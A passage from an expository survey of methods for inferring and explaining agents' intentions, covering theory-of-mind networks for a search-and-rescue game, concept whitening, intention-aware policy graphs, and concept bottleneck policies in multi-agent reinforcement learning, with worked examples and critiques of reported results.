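*Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara, 2021) models human players, who each had ten minutes to search a damaged building for 34 victims. Ten were critical victims, who died after five minutes, took 15 seconds to treat and were worth 30 points each. The other 24 took 7.5 seconds to treat and were worth 10 points each. In this system, an intention is a position on the map that the player means to reach, which in practice is a victim, a door or an opening into a room.

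The system models the player's mind in three parts, following the belief-desire-intention scheme. A belief model tracks where the player thinks things are. From those beliefs, a desire model outputs the player's intended position. An action model uses both the beliefs and the intended position to output the player's next action, such as turning, opening a door or treating a victim. Oguntola and colleagues wrote the belief and action models by hand and trained only the desire model within the pipeline, because if all three were networks trained together to predict actions, nothing would make the desire model's output represent an intention.

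The belief model is a grid with a probability for each type of block in each cell. Whatever the player sees gets probability 1. After each time step, every probability b becomes

(b + ε) / (1 + Kε)

where K is the number of block types and ε = 0.01 sets the rate of forgetting. If there were ten block types, a certainty would fall to 0.92 after one half-second step and to about 0.23 after ten seconds out of view. A person who has just walked past a victim will surely remember it for longer than that.

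The action model is A* search, a standard method for finding the shortest route. At each step, it extends the partial route with the lowest estimated total length, which is the distance travelled so far plus an estimate of the distance left. Given a position to reach, it returns the next action of a player following the shortest route.

The desire model had no labels to train on because nobody had recorded where the players meant to go. Normally one would compare the predicted action with the real one and adjust the network to reduce the error. That requires knowing how a small change in the network's output would change the predicted action, but a search procedure that returns a single action doesn't provide this information in a usable form.

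The solution is a further network, the inverse action model, which supplies the missing labels. Its basis is Bayes' rule again, with z for the intended position, b for the player's beliefs and a for the action:

p(z | b, a) ∝ p(a | b, z) p(z | b)

To train the network, Oguntola and colleagues ran the belief model over the recorded missions and sampled hypothetical intentions for each set of beliefs. They drew these from a prior, p(z | b), that is inversely proportional to distance for cells where the player believes there is a victim or door, and zero for all other cells. They used A* to find the action a player would take given each intention, then trained the network to predict the intention from the beliefs and the action.

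Suppose a player knows of a victim two cells away, a door four cells away and another victim eight cells away. The prior weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which normalize to 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. Suppose also that the best route to the near victim starts with a right turn, and the best routes to the door and the far victim start with a left turn. If the player turns left, that rules out the near victim, so the door now has probability 0.67 and the far victim 0.33.

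After training the inverse action model, Oguntola and colleagues applied it to the players' real actions and drew likely intentions from its output. They then trained the desire model to predict those intentions from beliefs alone, so it can predict a player's intention before the player moves.

Because A* returns a single action for each position, the likelihood in the formula is either 1 or 0, except for ties. The formula has no parameter like β to allow for a careless player, so someone who glances left before going right provides strong evidence for the wrong place, though the trained network may soften this by being imprecise. Oguntola and colleagues also mix the place the player reached next into the training target when the recording shows it. The labels are therefore not purely inferred, and the hidden goal is defined partly by later behaviour, as in next-interaction labels.

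### Concept whitening

So far the system outputs a place but no reason for it. To add reasons, Oguntola and colleagues used concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) introduced in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*. Each layer of a network represents its input as a list of numbers called activations. Normally these numbers are correlated, and a concept such as "critical victim in view" may be spread over many of them. Concept whitening reorganises one layer during training so that each named concept has its own number.

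The method first decorrelates the activations. It subtracts the average from each activation and applies a matrix W, which makes every activation's variance 1 and removes all correlation between them. This leaves a free choice, because rotating the axes afterwards cannot bring the correlations back. The method uses that freedom to line up the axes with the concepts. If z is the original list of activations, μ its average and Q the rotation, the new list is

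ẑ = QᵀW(z − μ)

For each concept j, the researchers collect example inputs where it applies. They then choose Q to maximize the sum, over all concepts, of the examples' average value on axis j.

In a layer with only two activations, for example, the inputs with a critical victim in view might average (0.6, 0.8) after whitening, so both numbers carry part of the concept. Rotating the first axis to point along (0.6, 0.8) changes that average to (1, 0), so only the first number carries the concept. But the axes must stay at right angles, so two concepts that the network represents in much the same way cannot both line up exactly with their axes.

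Training alternates between predicting intentions and adjusting the rotation, with an adjustment every five passes through the data. Oguntola and colleagues defined ten concepts. Four are ranges on the mission clock: up to three minutes, three to five, five to eight, and beyond eight. Three describe what the player knows about the game, and the other three indicate whether the player can see an opening, an ordinary victim or a critical victim.

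These concepts are possible reasons for an intention, not intentions themselves. The network still predicts a place on the map, and the concepts are meant to explain that prediction. In Ni and colleagues' approach, by contrast, "onion into the left pot" is both the concept and the predicted intention.

The reasons behind a player's intention can be more useful to a helper than the intention itself. Suppose the network predicts that a player will walk past a room after a signal that a critical victim is inside. If the most active concept is "critical victim in view", the player may be busy with someone else. If it is that the player doesn't know what the signal means, a helper could explain it. Oguntola and colleagues proposed this kind of advice but did not test it.

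### Accuracy in the rescue missions

*Establishing Human Observer Criterion in Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence Agents* (Huang et al., 2023) describes the rescue experiment, in which 57 participants each played three missions. At the door of a room, the game displayed one beep if the room held only ordinary victims and two if it held at least one critical victim. A third of the players learned what the beeps meant and how the two kinds of victim differed in points and treatment time. Another third learned only about the points and times, and the rest learned about neither the beeps nor the victims' differences.

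Oguntola and colleagues used 75 recorded missions and held out 20 per cent of them, or 15 missions, for testing. Without concept whitening, the network predicted the player's next place correctly 73.0 per cent of the time. With whitening and all ten concepts, it was right 84.0 per cent of the time. They then took concepts away, and also tried starting from the weights of the finished network without whitening:

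| Concepts | Trained from scratch | Started from the unwhitened network |
|---|---|---|
| No whitening | 73.0% | – |
| Field of view only | 41.2% | 54.9% |
| Field of view and clock | 69.2% | 77.9% |
| Field of view, clock and knowledge | 84.0% | 84.1% |

Whitening with the right concepts raised accuracy by eleven points, although people often assume that making a network easier to interpret reduces its accuracy. Whitening with the wrong concepts lowered accuracy to 41.2 per cent, which is a change of much more than eleven points. The method gave the researchers no way to tell in advance which concepts were right.

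It is also surprising that the clock and knowledge concepts help so much, because the desire model's input is the belief grid, which, as Oguntola and colleagues describe it, contains neither a clock nor a record of what the players had learned. The network must have picked up indirect signs of both. For example, the number of victims still untreated gives a rough idea of the time, and a player who understands the beeps may explore the building differently. The extra labels may therefore have helped the network detect features of the game that it would otherwise have missed.

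Those labels came from the experimenters, who knew what each player had learned because they had taught the players themselves. In a real emergency, nobody would have such a record for a new group of rescuers. Without the knowledge concepts, the network trained from scratch with whitening scored slightly below the one without whitening.

The test set is small, at fifteen missions, and Oguntola and colleagues report no margins of error or repeated training runs. If each mission included 40 visits to victims or rooms, there would be 600 predictions, and the standard error on 84 per cent would be about 1.5 points if they were independent. But predictions from one mission share a player and a building, so the standard error is probably larger. Oguntola and colleagues also do not state whether they kept all of a player's missions on the same side of the training-test split. If they did not, part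 of the accuracy might come from having trained on the same players.

The scoring shares a problem with next-interaction labels. The network makes a prediction every half-second between visits, and Oguntola and colleagues count the most common one as correct if it matches the place the player reached next. If a player heads for a critical victim but stops to treat someone nearer, a network that identified the original intention gets no credit. Predictions from the last second, when the player may be standing in the doorway, also count as much as those from the start of the walk. The 84 per cent figure therefore measures how well the system forecasts the next stop and doesn't test whether it inferred the hidden goals.

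Players' knowledge is easier to check than their intentions. Huang and colleagues quizzed the participants on what they had learned and repeated the training after a wrong answer, so the experiment had an independent record of what each player knew, but none of where each player meant to go. They used the record of knowledge to test whether programs and human observers could work out a player's training from the player's behaviour.

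Oguntola and colleagues also examined whether the concepts explain the predictions. When the network predicted that a player would go to a critical victim, the concepts for the mission clock after five minutes had zero average activation, as expected, because critical victims are dead by then. When it predicted an ordinary victim or an opening, the most active concept was seeing one. A simple decision tree given only the ten concept activations was 93.0 per cent accurate at identifying which of the three kinds of place the network had predicted.

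This shows that the activations contain information about the prediction, but the prediction may not depend on them. The network has direct connections from its early layers to its late ones, which bypass the whitened layer. The prediction could rely on those connections while the concept activations only vary along with it. Changing a concept's activation and checking whether the predicted place changes would help settle this. Oguntola and colleagues leave this test for future work.

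### Policy graphs

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues record an agent's behaviour and count what it does, without using a planner. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), a longer account of their method, is meant for agents whose rewards and internal workings are unknown and which may not be rational. A* would be a poor model of such agents.

The observer translates each moment of a recording into a short description, such as "holding an onion, facing a pot with two onions in it". Each distinct description is a state. The observer then counts how often the agent takes each action in each state and records which state follows. This produces a policy graph, with states as points and actions as the arrows between them. The descriptions must be short because a full description of the kitchen would hardly ever recur, leaving almost nothing to count. The method assumes that what happens next depends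 only on the current state.

A person then proposes what the agent may want. A desire, in this scheme, is an action performed in a certain region of states, such as using the interact button while holding an onion and facing the left pot. The agent's intention to fulfil a desire d from state s is the probability that it will go on to do so. To calculate it, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the paths that start from s and end with the desired action in the right region:

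I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(desired action | last state of the path)

Here is an invented graph with four states, where the desire is to put an onion in the left pot:

| State | What happens next | Share of time | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-handed | takes an onion (0.4) or does something else (0.6) | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Carrying an onion | goes to the left pot (0.8) or does something else (0.2) | 0.18 | 0.78 |
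| At the left pot with an onion | puts it in (0.9) or backs away, still carrying it (0.1) | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| Doing something else | the trip ends | 0.28 | 0 |

The calculation works backwards from the pot, where the cook fulfils the desire straight away with probability 0.9. This adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to the intention of a cook who is carrying an onion, and 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.29 to that of an empty-handed cook. A cook who backs away from the pot may return, which adds another 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072 at the pot, and this is passed backwards in the same way. Each round adds less, and the totals settle at 0.98 at the pot, 0.78 when carrying an onion and 0.31 when empty-handed. In practice, the program stops passing an addition back once it falls below a small cut-off.

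That cut-off matters because the definition sets no deadline. Suppose the trip did not end, and a cook who did something else always came back empty-handed to start again. That cook would eventually put an onion in the left pot, so the full sum would be 1 in all four states, and the cook would count as fully intending to fill the left pot even while delivering soup. The cut-off prevents this by dropping long, roundabout paths, so it acts as a time limit, though the definition doesn't give one as a number of steps.

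### Interpretability and reliability

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues attribute an intention only in states where its value reaches a commitment threshold, because an observer would not want to explain an action by an intention with a value of 0.05. They then measure interpretability, which is the share of time in which the observer can attribute the intention, and reliability, which is the average probability that the agent will fulfil the intention once the observer has attributed it.

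With a threshold of 0.5, the observer of the four-state graph attributes the intention when the cook is carrying an onion or standing at the pot with one. Interpretability is 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.32, and reliability is about 0.87. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 also includes the empty-handed cook, which raises interpretability to 0.72 but reduces reliability to about 0.56. Raising it to 0.9 leaves only the cook at the pot, with interpretability of 0.14 and reliability of 0.98. Whoever wants the explanation can choose the trade-off.

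The program can also use the graph to answer three kinds of question. When asked what the agent intends, it lists the desires above the threshold. When asked why the agent took an action, it checks whether the action makes a desire more likely to be fulfilled. In the invented graph, walking to the pot raises the intention from 0.78 to 0.98, so the cook walked there to put the onion in. When asked how the agent will fulfil a desire, the program follows the arrows with the highest intention values.

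Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built graphs from 1,500 games of Overcooked for each pair of cooks. When one program, which had trained with an imitation of a human player, held a dish in front of a finished soup, the method scored its intention to serve at only 0.505. The graph showed why. The partner was near the dishes and often took one, then stopped cooking because it was stuck holding the dish with no soup to put in it. In about half of such cases, the program let the partner serve instead. In another kitchen, where the partner had to pass onions over a counter, a separate program trained in the same way spent 80 per cent of its time waiting for onions, and the method attributed few intentions to it.

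### An application to driving

In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 830 recordings of a car in city traffic, each about 20 seconds long. They described each moment with eleven features, including the car's speed, its position in the lane and whether there was a pedestrian, crossing or stop sign ahead. A desire could now include several actions, so either braking or stopping counted as letting a pedestrian cross. They listed safe desires, such as keeping to a lane, and unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign.

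With a threshold of 0.5, at least one intention could be attributed to the car 75.7 per cent of the time, with a reliability of 92.0 per cent. The figures were 75.4 and 91.6 per cent for the safe desires alone, and 6.2 and 85.9 per cent for the unsafe ones.

Much of that coverage comes from keeping to a lane, which was the only desire they could attribute often. It is also very easy to fulfil. A car that is moving forward in its lane and not about to turn fulfils it by accelerating, braking or going straight on. Letting a pedestrian cross at a crossing is more informative, but Montese and colleagues could attribute that intention only 1.0 per cent of the time. They put its reliability at 83.6 per cent and suggest that in many of the remaining cases the car steered round the pedestrian, or the pedestrian was not in its lane. (The paper gives the same 83.6 per cent for stop signs and traffic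 lights, which may be a copying slip.)

Reliability also means less here than it would in a test on new data, because Montese and colleagues calculate it from the graph's probabilities, which come from the same recordings. It is a predicted probability of fulfilment, and it is accurate only if the future depends on the current state alone. With a threshold of 0.5, it cannot fall below 50 per cent for any intention they attribute. The 84.0 per cent reported by Oguntola and colleagues comes from missions that were not in their network's training data, so the two figures are not comparable.

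The unsafe desires show how far this definition is from the ordinary idea of an intention. In this scheme, a car ignores a stop sign if it does anything other than brake or stop while moving near one. The definition does not distinguish a driver who decides to run the sign from one who never saw it. A car that holds its speed for half a second and then brakes properly fulfils both the desire to ignore the sign and the desire to stop for it. Montese and colleagues attributed the intention to ignore a stop sign 3.2 per cent of the time, but this does not establish that the driver meant to break the law that often.

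The answers also depend on the list of desires. In one recording, the car was changing lanes when another vehicle cut in without signalling, and the car braked. When asked why, the program's only answer was that braking served a change to the left lane, which it had a 0.2 probability of helping by only 0.008. The obvious answer, avoiding a crash, was not on the list. To fill such gaps, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues have a person look for states where the graph shows no intention, propose new desires and try again. In this case, though, the program did find an intention, but an implausible one.

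Another oddity was that the intention to change lanes appeared later than the manoeuvre itself. Montese and colleagues traced the delay to a lane divider missing from the map data. At night, the car never showed an intention either to stop at a stop sign or to ignore one. The cause could be a weakness in the car's vision, errors in the labels, or a lack of stop signs on the night-time routes.

### Wanting to and being able to

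In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) identifies a deeper problem. The probability that an agent will fulfil a desire depends on both the agent's choices and what its surroundings allow, and a single number cannot separate the two. For example, the program that spent most of its time waiting for onions may have intended to cook throughout, but it was unlikely to succeed soon without them, so its measured intention was low.

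As a remedy, she proposes also calculating a potential intention, the highest intention value the agent could reach if it chose every action with that desire in mind. In the four-state graph, the empty-handed cook has an intention of 0.31. If every branch is the cook's own choice, the potential intention is 1, and the cook is not trying very hard. Suppose instead that the cook always reaches for an onion, but a partner gets in the way and ends the trip 60 per cent of the time. The intention is still 0.31, but the potential intention is only 0.4, so the cook is doing most of what it can.

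Montese describes this as work in progress and gives no results. It would bring the method closer to the hidden-goal view, since it tries to separate the agent's aim from its luck. It would still rely on recorded behaviour, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that a policy graph cannot support reasoning about actions the agent never took. If a cook has never gone to the left pot, the graph contains no path to it, and the observer cannot tell whether the cook didn't want to go there or couldn't get there.

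## Concept bottlenecks inside agents

People who build their own agents can put named variables inside an agent, make its actions depend on them, and overwrite one to see whether its behaviour changes. This lets them test what the agent would have done if it had believed or wanted something else, which an observer cannot find out from recordings alone. In this approach, an intention is the value of a variable that guides the agent's next action, and beliefs can have their own variables.

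Such variables are most useful when something goes wrong. Suppose a cook carries an onion to a pot that is already full, with three onions in it. From the outside, a cook that misread the pot looks the same as one that read it correctly and chose badly. If the cook has to output a number for "onions in the left pot" before it can choose a move, a person can look at that number. If it is two, the cook misread the pot, and the person can change it to three and check whether the cook turns back for a dish. If it is three, the fault lies in how the cook uses the number, so editing the number won't fix it.

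The builders of an agent with a concept bottleneck must list the concepts in advance and supply their true values during training. The agent can use only those concepts to choose its actions, unless it has a second route from observation to action. In that case, the listed concepts may explain only part of what it does.

### Concept bottleneck models

The design comes from image classification. A few early systems predicted attributes first and then classified from those alone, but ordinary neural networks overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revisited the idea with a simple recipe. They took an ordinary network, resized one layer so that it had one unit per concept, and trained each unit to predict its concept. If g is the part of the network that turns an input x into concept values, and f is the part that turns those values into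 an answer ŷ, then

ŷ = f(g(x))

The function f receives only the concept values. In one task, x was a knee x-ray, the ten concepts included bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and ŷ was a grade of arthritis severity. In the other, the network identified a bird's species from 112 attributes such as wing colour.

The two parts can learn separately or together. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts while f learns the answer from their true values, so f meets g's mistakes only once the finished network is in use. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions, which allows f to rely less on a concept that g often gets wrong. In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimizing

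L = L_answer + λ L_concepts

With λ close to zero this is an ordinary network, and with a very large λ it approaches sequential training.

Joint training lets the concepts drift towards whatever helps with the answer. Its error rate on the birds was 19.9 per cent, compared with 24.0 for independent training, 24.3 for sequential training and 17.5 for an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues set λ to only 0.01 there, so training penalised the drift only lightly. On the x-rays, all three schemes did about as well as the ordinary network or slightly better. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes independent training as keeping concepts closest to their human meanings but tending to be less accurate, and sequential training as a compromise that limits leakage, which is information in a concept's value beyond what its name describes. Almudévar,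 Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the design doesn't restrict information, because a unit can predict its concept well and also encode other things.

A concept intervention replaces a concept value and runs f again. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can set that concept to zero and get a new grade. In simulations by Koh and colleagues, correcting some of the concept mistakes made the network substantially more accurate than an ordinary one. The correction changes only the network's estimate. A network may use swelling to predict arthritis because the two occur together, so changing the swelling value changes the grade, even if reducing the swelling in a real knee would not improve the arthritis.

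Koh and colleagues contrast their design with two others that use concepts. Some networks predict concepts as a side task and compute the answer directly from the input, so changing a concept value doesn't affect the answer. In others, f receives both the concepts and the input, so information from the input can counteract the new value, much as it would in the search-and-rescue network.

### How an intention classifier differs

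The theory-of-mind network of Ni and colleagues has only the first half of this design. It outputs 44 concept values, which the observer uses to pick a specialist policy. That policy then chooses moves from its own view of the kitchen.

In the earlier worked example, the global network gave the left pot 0.7 and the right pot 0.2, and the observer chose cluster A's specialist. Suppose a person overwrites those values with 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence rises from about 0.06 to 3.12 for cluster A and falls from about 0.72 to 0.46 for cluster B, so on that step alone the observer would switch to cluster B's specialist. But the new specialist never receives the corrected values, so if the partner still appears to be heading for the left pot, the specialist may act on that instead.

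The concepts therefore affect only the choice of policy. With three clusters, the 44 values determine only which of three policies chooses the observer's next move, and each policy still receives everything the observer can see. In a concept bottleneck, the move itself depends directly on the concepts.

An observer can use a classifier on people, but a bottleneck has to be part of the agent that makes the decision, so only the agent's builders can install one. When they do, it can provide better evidence than a classifier of why the agent acted.

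### Concept bottleneck policies

Grupen, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, brought the design to teams of agents that learn by trial and error. Their concept bottleneck policy splits an ordinary policy in two:

π(a | o) = f(a | g(o))

Here g turns the observation o into concept values, and f gives each action a probability based on those values alone. Training adds a concept loss to the usual reinforcement learning loss, much as in joint training. The reward comes only from the game, so an agent earns no extra reward for staying where concepts are easy to predict. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, a doctoral dissertation by Grupen (2023), describes the method and experiments in detail.

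One of the games is similar to Overcooked but uses tomatoes instead of onions. Each cook receives its own position and direction and a picture of the five-by-five grid of tiles around it. The concepts cover where the cooks and objects are, which way each cook is facing, what each is carrying, and how far along the soup is.

Grupen suggests using the concepts to investigate collisions. Suppose two cooks walk into each other, and just beforehand one cook's concepts placed its partner two tiles from where the partner really was, while the other cook's were accurate. Comparing each cook's concepts with the true positions would show which cook misjudged the other's location. Grupen offers this as an illustration, not an experiment. The method would also miss some misjudgements, because the concepts include where the partner is but not where it is about to go. Two cooks could know each other's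 positions exactly and still collide because one expected the other to turn.

The experiments rely on overwriting concepts. In one kitchen, each side had its own ingredients and pots, so two cooks could score well either by sharing the work or by ignoring each other. To tell which a pair had learned, Grupen blanked out each cook's concepts about its partner. The score collapsed for a pair in which one cook fetched tomatoes and the other served soup, but stayed the same for a pair that kept to opposite sides. In a kitchen with a solid divider, where cooks had to pass items across, blanking the same concepts cut the score to nearly zero for every trained pair.

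When Grupen blanked the partner concepts one at a time, only blanking the partner's direction lowered the coordinating cooks' score. The score also fell when Grupen replaced the direction with the network's typical output for a direction the partner often faced. This rules out an unfamiliar direction, such as a blank one, as the cause, but perhaps not an unfamiliar combination of concepts, since even a common direction can conflict with what the other concepts indicate about the partner. Cooks trained without the direction concept relied instead on whether the partner was carrying soup.

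An experiment with a capture-the-flag game comes closer to inferring intentions. Partway through training, Grupen overwrote concepts inside two red agents. One did worse when Grupen overwrote its concepts of itself, its own team's flag or the blue attacker, which suggested that it was defending. The other depended on its concepts of both flags and every agent, which suggested that it was attacking. Replays confirmed both roles. The agents had no concept called "defend", so Grupen inferred the roles from the concepts each one depended on.

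In the game Clean Up, agents harvest fruit that grows only if somebody cleans a river. Interventions that reduced agent 1's reward also reduced agent 2's, which made the two look like collaborators. Grupen then used a sparse regression to find interventions with similar effects. The strongest link was between agent 1's estimate of the nearest pollution and its estimate of the direction of agent 4, which cleaned the river. The regression found no link between agent 1's and agent 2's concepts of each other. Grupen concludes that agent 1 used agent 4's movements to time its harvest, and that disturbing either estimate made agent 1 get in agent 2's way. The regression shows only that the two interventions had similar results, so this explanation also depends on watching the agents play.

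The bottleneck did not reduce scores when λ was 0.5 or lower. Scores fell when λ was above 0.75, and at 5 or more they collapsed in every environment except the simplest kitchen, because learning to predict the concepts interfered with learning to play.

### Overwriting concepts in a game of tag

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested bottlenecks with and without a residual, an unnamed channel beside the concept layer that carries what the concepts leave out. In their game, attackers try to reach a goal and defenders try to tag them first. The attackers follow fixed strategies, and only the defenders learn. The defenders have five concepts:

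- Target: which attacker to pursue
- Range: whether that attacker is close enough to tag
- Strategy: whether the attackers are sweeping left, sweeping right or moving at random
- Orientation: the relative angle of each attacker
- Position: the distance to each attacker

Target comes closest to being the defender's own intention, while Strategy describes what the other team intends to do. A rule labels Target by picking the nearest attacker and keeping that choice until someone tags that attacker. Zabounidis and colleagues added the rule to stop defenders from switching back and forth between two equally close attackers. The rule in effect gives each defender a commitment of the kind Bratman describes, but the designers choose that commitment and the defender only learns to predict it.

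One version had all five concepts and no residual. Another had only Target, Range and Strategy, plus a residual that whitening partly decorrelated from them. A third had no concepts. The table gives the defenders' win rates. For the corrected columns, a program replaced any wrong concept value with the right one at every step.

| Game | No concepts | Five concepts | Five, corrected | Three and residual | Three and residual, corrected |
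|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 2, simulated | 19% | 83% | 84% | 51% | 55% |
| 3 against 3, simulated | 16% | 74% | 80% | 55% | 57% |
| 5 against 5, simulated | 31% | 78% | 86% | 32% | 40% |
| 2 against 2, real robots | 35% | 25% | 95% | 10% | 0% |

All three versions received the same observations, so the concepts gave the defenders no extra information during play. The large gain in simulation must have come from training, where the true concept values gave the network a training signal besides reward. Each simulated figure comes from only two training runs, and with the residual, runs of the same version differed widely.

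Zabounidis and colleagues also forced individual concepts to fixed values. With Strategy set to "left" or "right", the defenders moved to that side to intercept. With Range set to "yes", they were far more likely to try a tag. When both defenders had the same attacker as Target, they won less often. The first two results match the concepts' names. The evidence for Target is weaker because a win rate doesn't show whether the defenders chased the attacker that the concept named.

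Orientation and Position had no such single test, but a version trained without them or a residual won only 23 per cent of the two-a-side games. Adding the residual raised this to 51 per cent, so the residual must have carried useful information that the three remaining concepts did not, and nobody can correct that information by hand.

The policies had trained only in simulation, and the real robots moved differently. Over 20 games with the real robots, correcting all five concepts raised the win rate from 25 to 95 per cent. Correcting just Orientation and Position gave 80 per cent, and correcting just the other three gave 20 per cent. The mean squared error for Orientation was 3.48 (in radians squared), whereas always guessing zero would give about 3.3 if every angle were equally common. The network's predictions were therefore practically useless for telling which way the attackers lay.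 Because the concepts were named, this fault could be traced to Orientation, and the builders could have replaced the prediction with a simple calculation from the robots' tracked positions. Robots using policies without concepts won more games than those using uncorrected concepts, but they did so by driving in circles and tagging constantly, regardless of the attackers.

### Beliefs about other agents' beliefs

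*Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) uses the concept layer to represent an agent's beliefs. The agents also have a residual, which is meant to contain nothing that the beliefs already cover. Otherwise an agent could act on the residual and ignore its named beliefs.

Whitening removes correlation, but two variables can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. Suppose a belief b is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the residual z is b². Their correlation is zero, yet z reveals whether b is zero. Mutual information detects this kind of dependence:

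I(B; Z) = Σ p(b, z) log [ p(b, z) / (p(b) p(z)) ]

It is zero only when the two variables are independent. In the example it is about 0.92 of the 1.58 bits needed to specify b.

To reduce the residual's dependence on the beliefs, Oguntola and colleagues trained a helper network to predict the residual from the beliefs. They compared how well the network predicted the residual that belonged to those beliefs with how well it predicted residuals from other situations. If the beliefs carry no information about the residual, the two scores are equal. Training the agent to close the gap between the scores pushes the residual towards independence, although a weak helper network could miss some of the dependence.

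Each agent also predicts what every other agent believes, and earns extra reward when these predictions are accurate:

r = r_task − λ × (average error in predicting the agents' beliefs)

Because this is a reward, it affects where the agent goes as well as what it predicts. An agent can get more reward by moving to where it can watch the others. The reward cannot change an agent's own belief network, which learns only from the true answers, so an agent cannot increase its reward by outputting false beliefs.

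The test was a game of deception with two landmarks, one of which was the target. Two good agents earned more by having one of them close to the target and keeping an adversary away from it. They received a distance reading that helped them work out which landmark was the target, whereas the adversary had to judge from their movements. The named beliefs were which landmark was the target and how much each good agent's distance counted towards the reward. Average rewards over five training runs, with the reported variance in brackets, were:

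| Beliefs in use | Good agents | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.889 (0.23) | −15.32 (0.51) |
| Own beliefs, all agents | 2.209 (0.11) | −15.17 (0.29) |
| Good agents also predict others' beliefs | 2.760 (0.44) | −17.78 (0.32) |
| Adversary also predicts others' beliefs | 1.636 (0.41) | −14.01 (0.30) |

Each side did better when it predicted others' beliefs than when it used only its own. If the figures in brackets are the variance between the five runs, the good agents' gain of 0.55 is only about 1.7 standard errors, but the fall of 2.61 in the adversary's reward is far too large to be chance. The results come from a single simple game, and Oguntola and colleagues call them preliminary.

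The incentive to mislead the adversary comes from the game's own reward. The reward for predicting beliefs does not in itself encourage deception, because an adversary that is sure of the right landmark is as predictable as one that is sure of the wrong one. Better predictions may, however, help an agent act on the incentive to mislead. In some games the good agents swapped landmarks, as they might if they were trying to confuse the adversary.

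Oguntola and colleagues use "belief" to mean a prediction of the true state. Suppose a cook sees two onions in the left pot and turns away, and somebody adds a third. The training label for the cook's belief changes to three at once, although a sensible cook would still believe there were two. If the network outputs two, training counts this as an error. A false belief can therefore appear only as a wrong prediction, and the prediction alone doesn't show whether the agent was misled or its network is inaccurate. The adversary in the deception game has the same problem because its label is always the true target. A successful bluff and a poorly trained network would both raise its prediction error.

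### A shortcut in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built Atari-playing agents called SCoBots that have several concept layers. The first layer lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size. The next applies fixed formulas to produce relations such as the distance between two objects. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and an algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree that a person can follow from the relations to the chosen button. The agents scored about as well as ordinary deep networks, or better, on nine games.

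In Pong, a player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The tree for one state showed that the agent chose its move by the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 0.99.

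Delfosse and colleagues confirmed the finding by making the opponent invisible while letting it go on playing. The agent's score dropped to the level of random play, as did the scores of ordinary deep networks. Maps of which parts of the screen mattered to those networks had highlighted both paddles and the ball, so anyone checking the maps would have thought the networks were following the ball. The researchers then deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent, which could play with the opponent visible or hidden.

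The deep networks depended on the opponent in the same way, and hiding it would have revealed this without any concepts. The tree gave the researchers a reason to try hiding it, because the opponent's paddle was on the object list and its position came from the game's memory, which left little doubt about what the name referred to. With real cameras, there is no guarantee that a name refers to the right object. However, when Delfosse and colleagues made the object list miss 5 per cent of objects and shifted positions by a few pixels, the neural-network versions of their agents still learned comparable policies on all but one game.

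### Selecting concepts and testing the bottleneck

People wrote the concept lists for all these agents by hand. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) automates part of that work by choosing a small set from a longer list of candidates. A concept is worth including if, without it, the agent would confuse states that call for different actions. "Onions in the left pot" passes this test because a cook without it cannot tell when to fetch a dish.

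To make this precise, let Q(s, a) be the total future reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. The difference between two states is the largest gap between their Q values for any action. A concept set's error ε is the largest difference between any two states to which it gives the same description. The reward lost by acting on the concepts instead of the full state is then at most

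2ε / (1 − γ)²

where γ sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99 this is 20,000ε, so the guarantee means little unless ε is tiny. As a guide for choosing concepts it seems to work better. Raman and colleagues report that their algorithm recovered hand-picked sets, matched or exceeded their performance, and made corrections during play more effective.

The algorithm still needs the list of candidate concepts and Q values from an existing policy. It also selects concepts that are useful to the agent, which may not be the ones useful to the reader. If two intentions lead to the same best action, the algorithm may drop the concept that separates them, although an observer trying to understand the agent might want that distinction.

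*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, recommends checking whether a network really uses its concepts by supplying wrong values as well as right ones. A network that bypasses its concepts should lose little accuracy when they are wrong, so a large drop suggests that it uses them. Grupen's test of blanking concepts works in a similar way. The tag defenders' win rates with corrected concepts are weaker evidence, since a correction can also fail to help because the values were already accurate.

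*Prism* (2026) applies two such tests to an agent that plays the board game Go and assigns each position to one concept. The first replaces the concept in each of 500 positions with five alternatives in turn and counts how often the move changes. The second replaces the agent's moves with random legal ones whenever a given concept is active. The agent normally won every game against the program GnuGo, but it won 51.8 per cent when its moves were randomised for a concept labelled C16, which was active in 15.4 per cent of positions. Randomising the moves for three other concepts lowered the win rate by 7 to 9 percentage points, and for each of the remaining 60 by less than 5. The agent's moves in C16 positions therefore matter a great deal for winning, but the test doesn't show what C16 means, because random moves in those positions would do the same damage whatever the concept was called.

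## Concept activation vectors and probes

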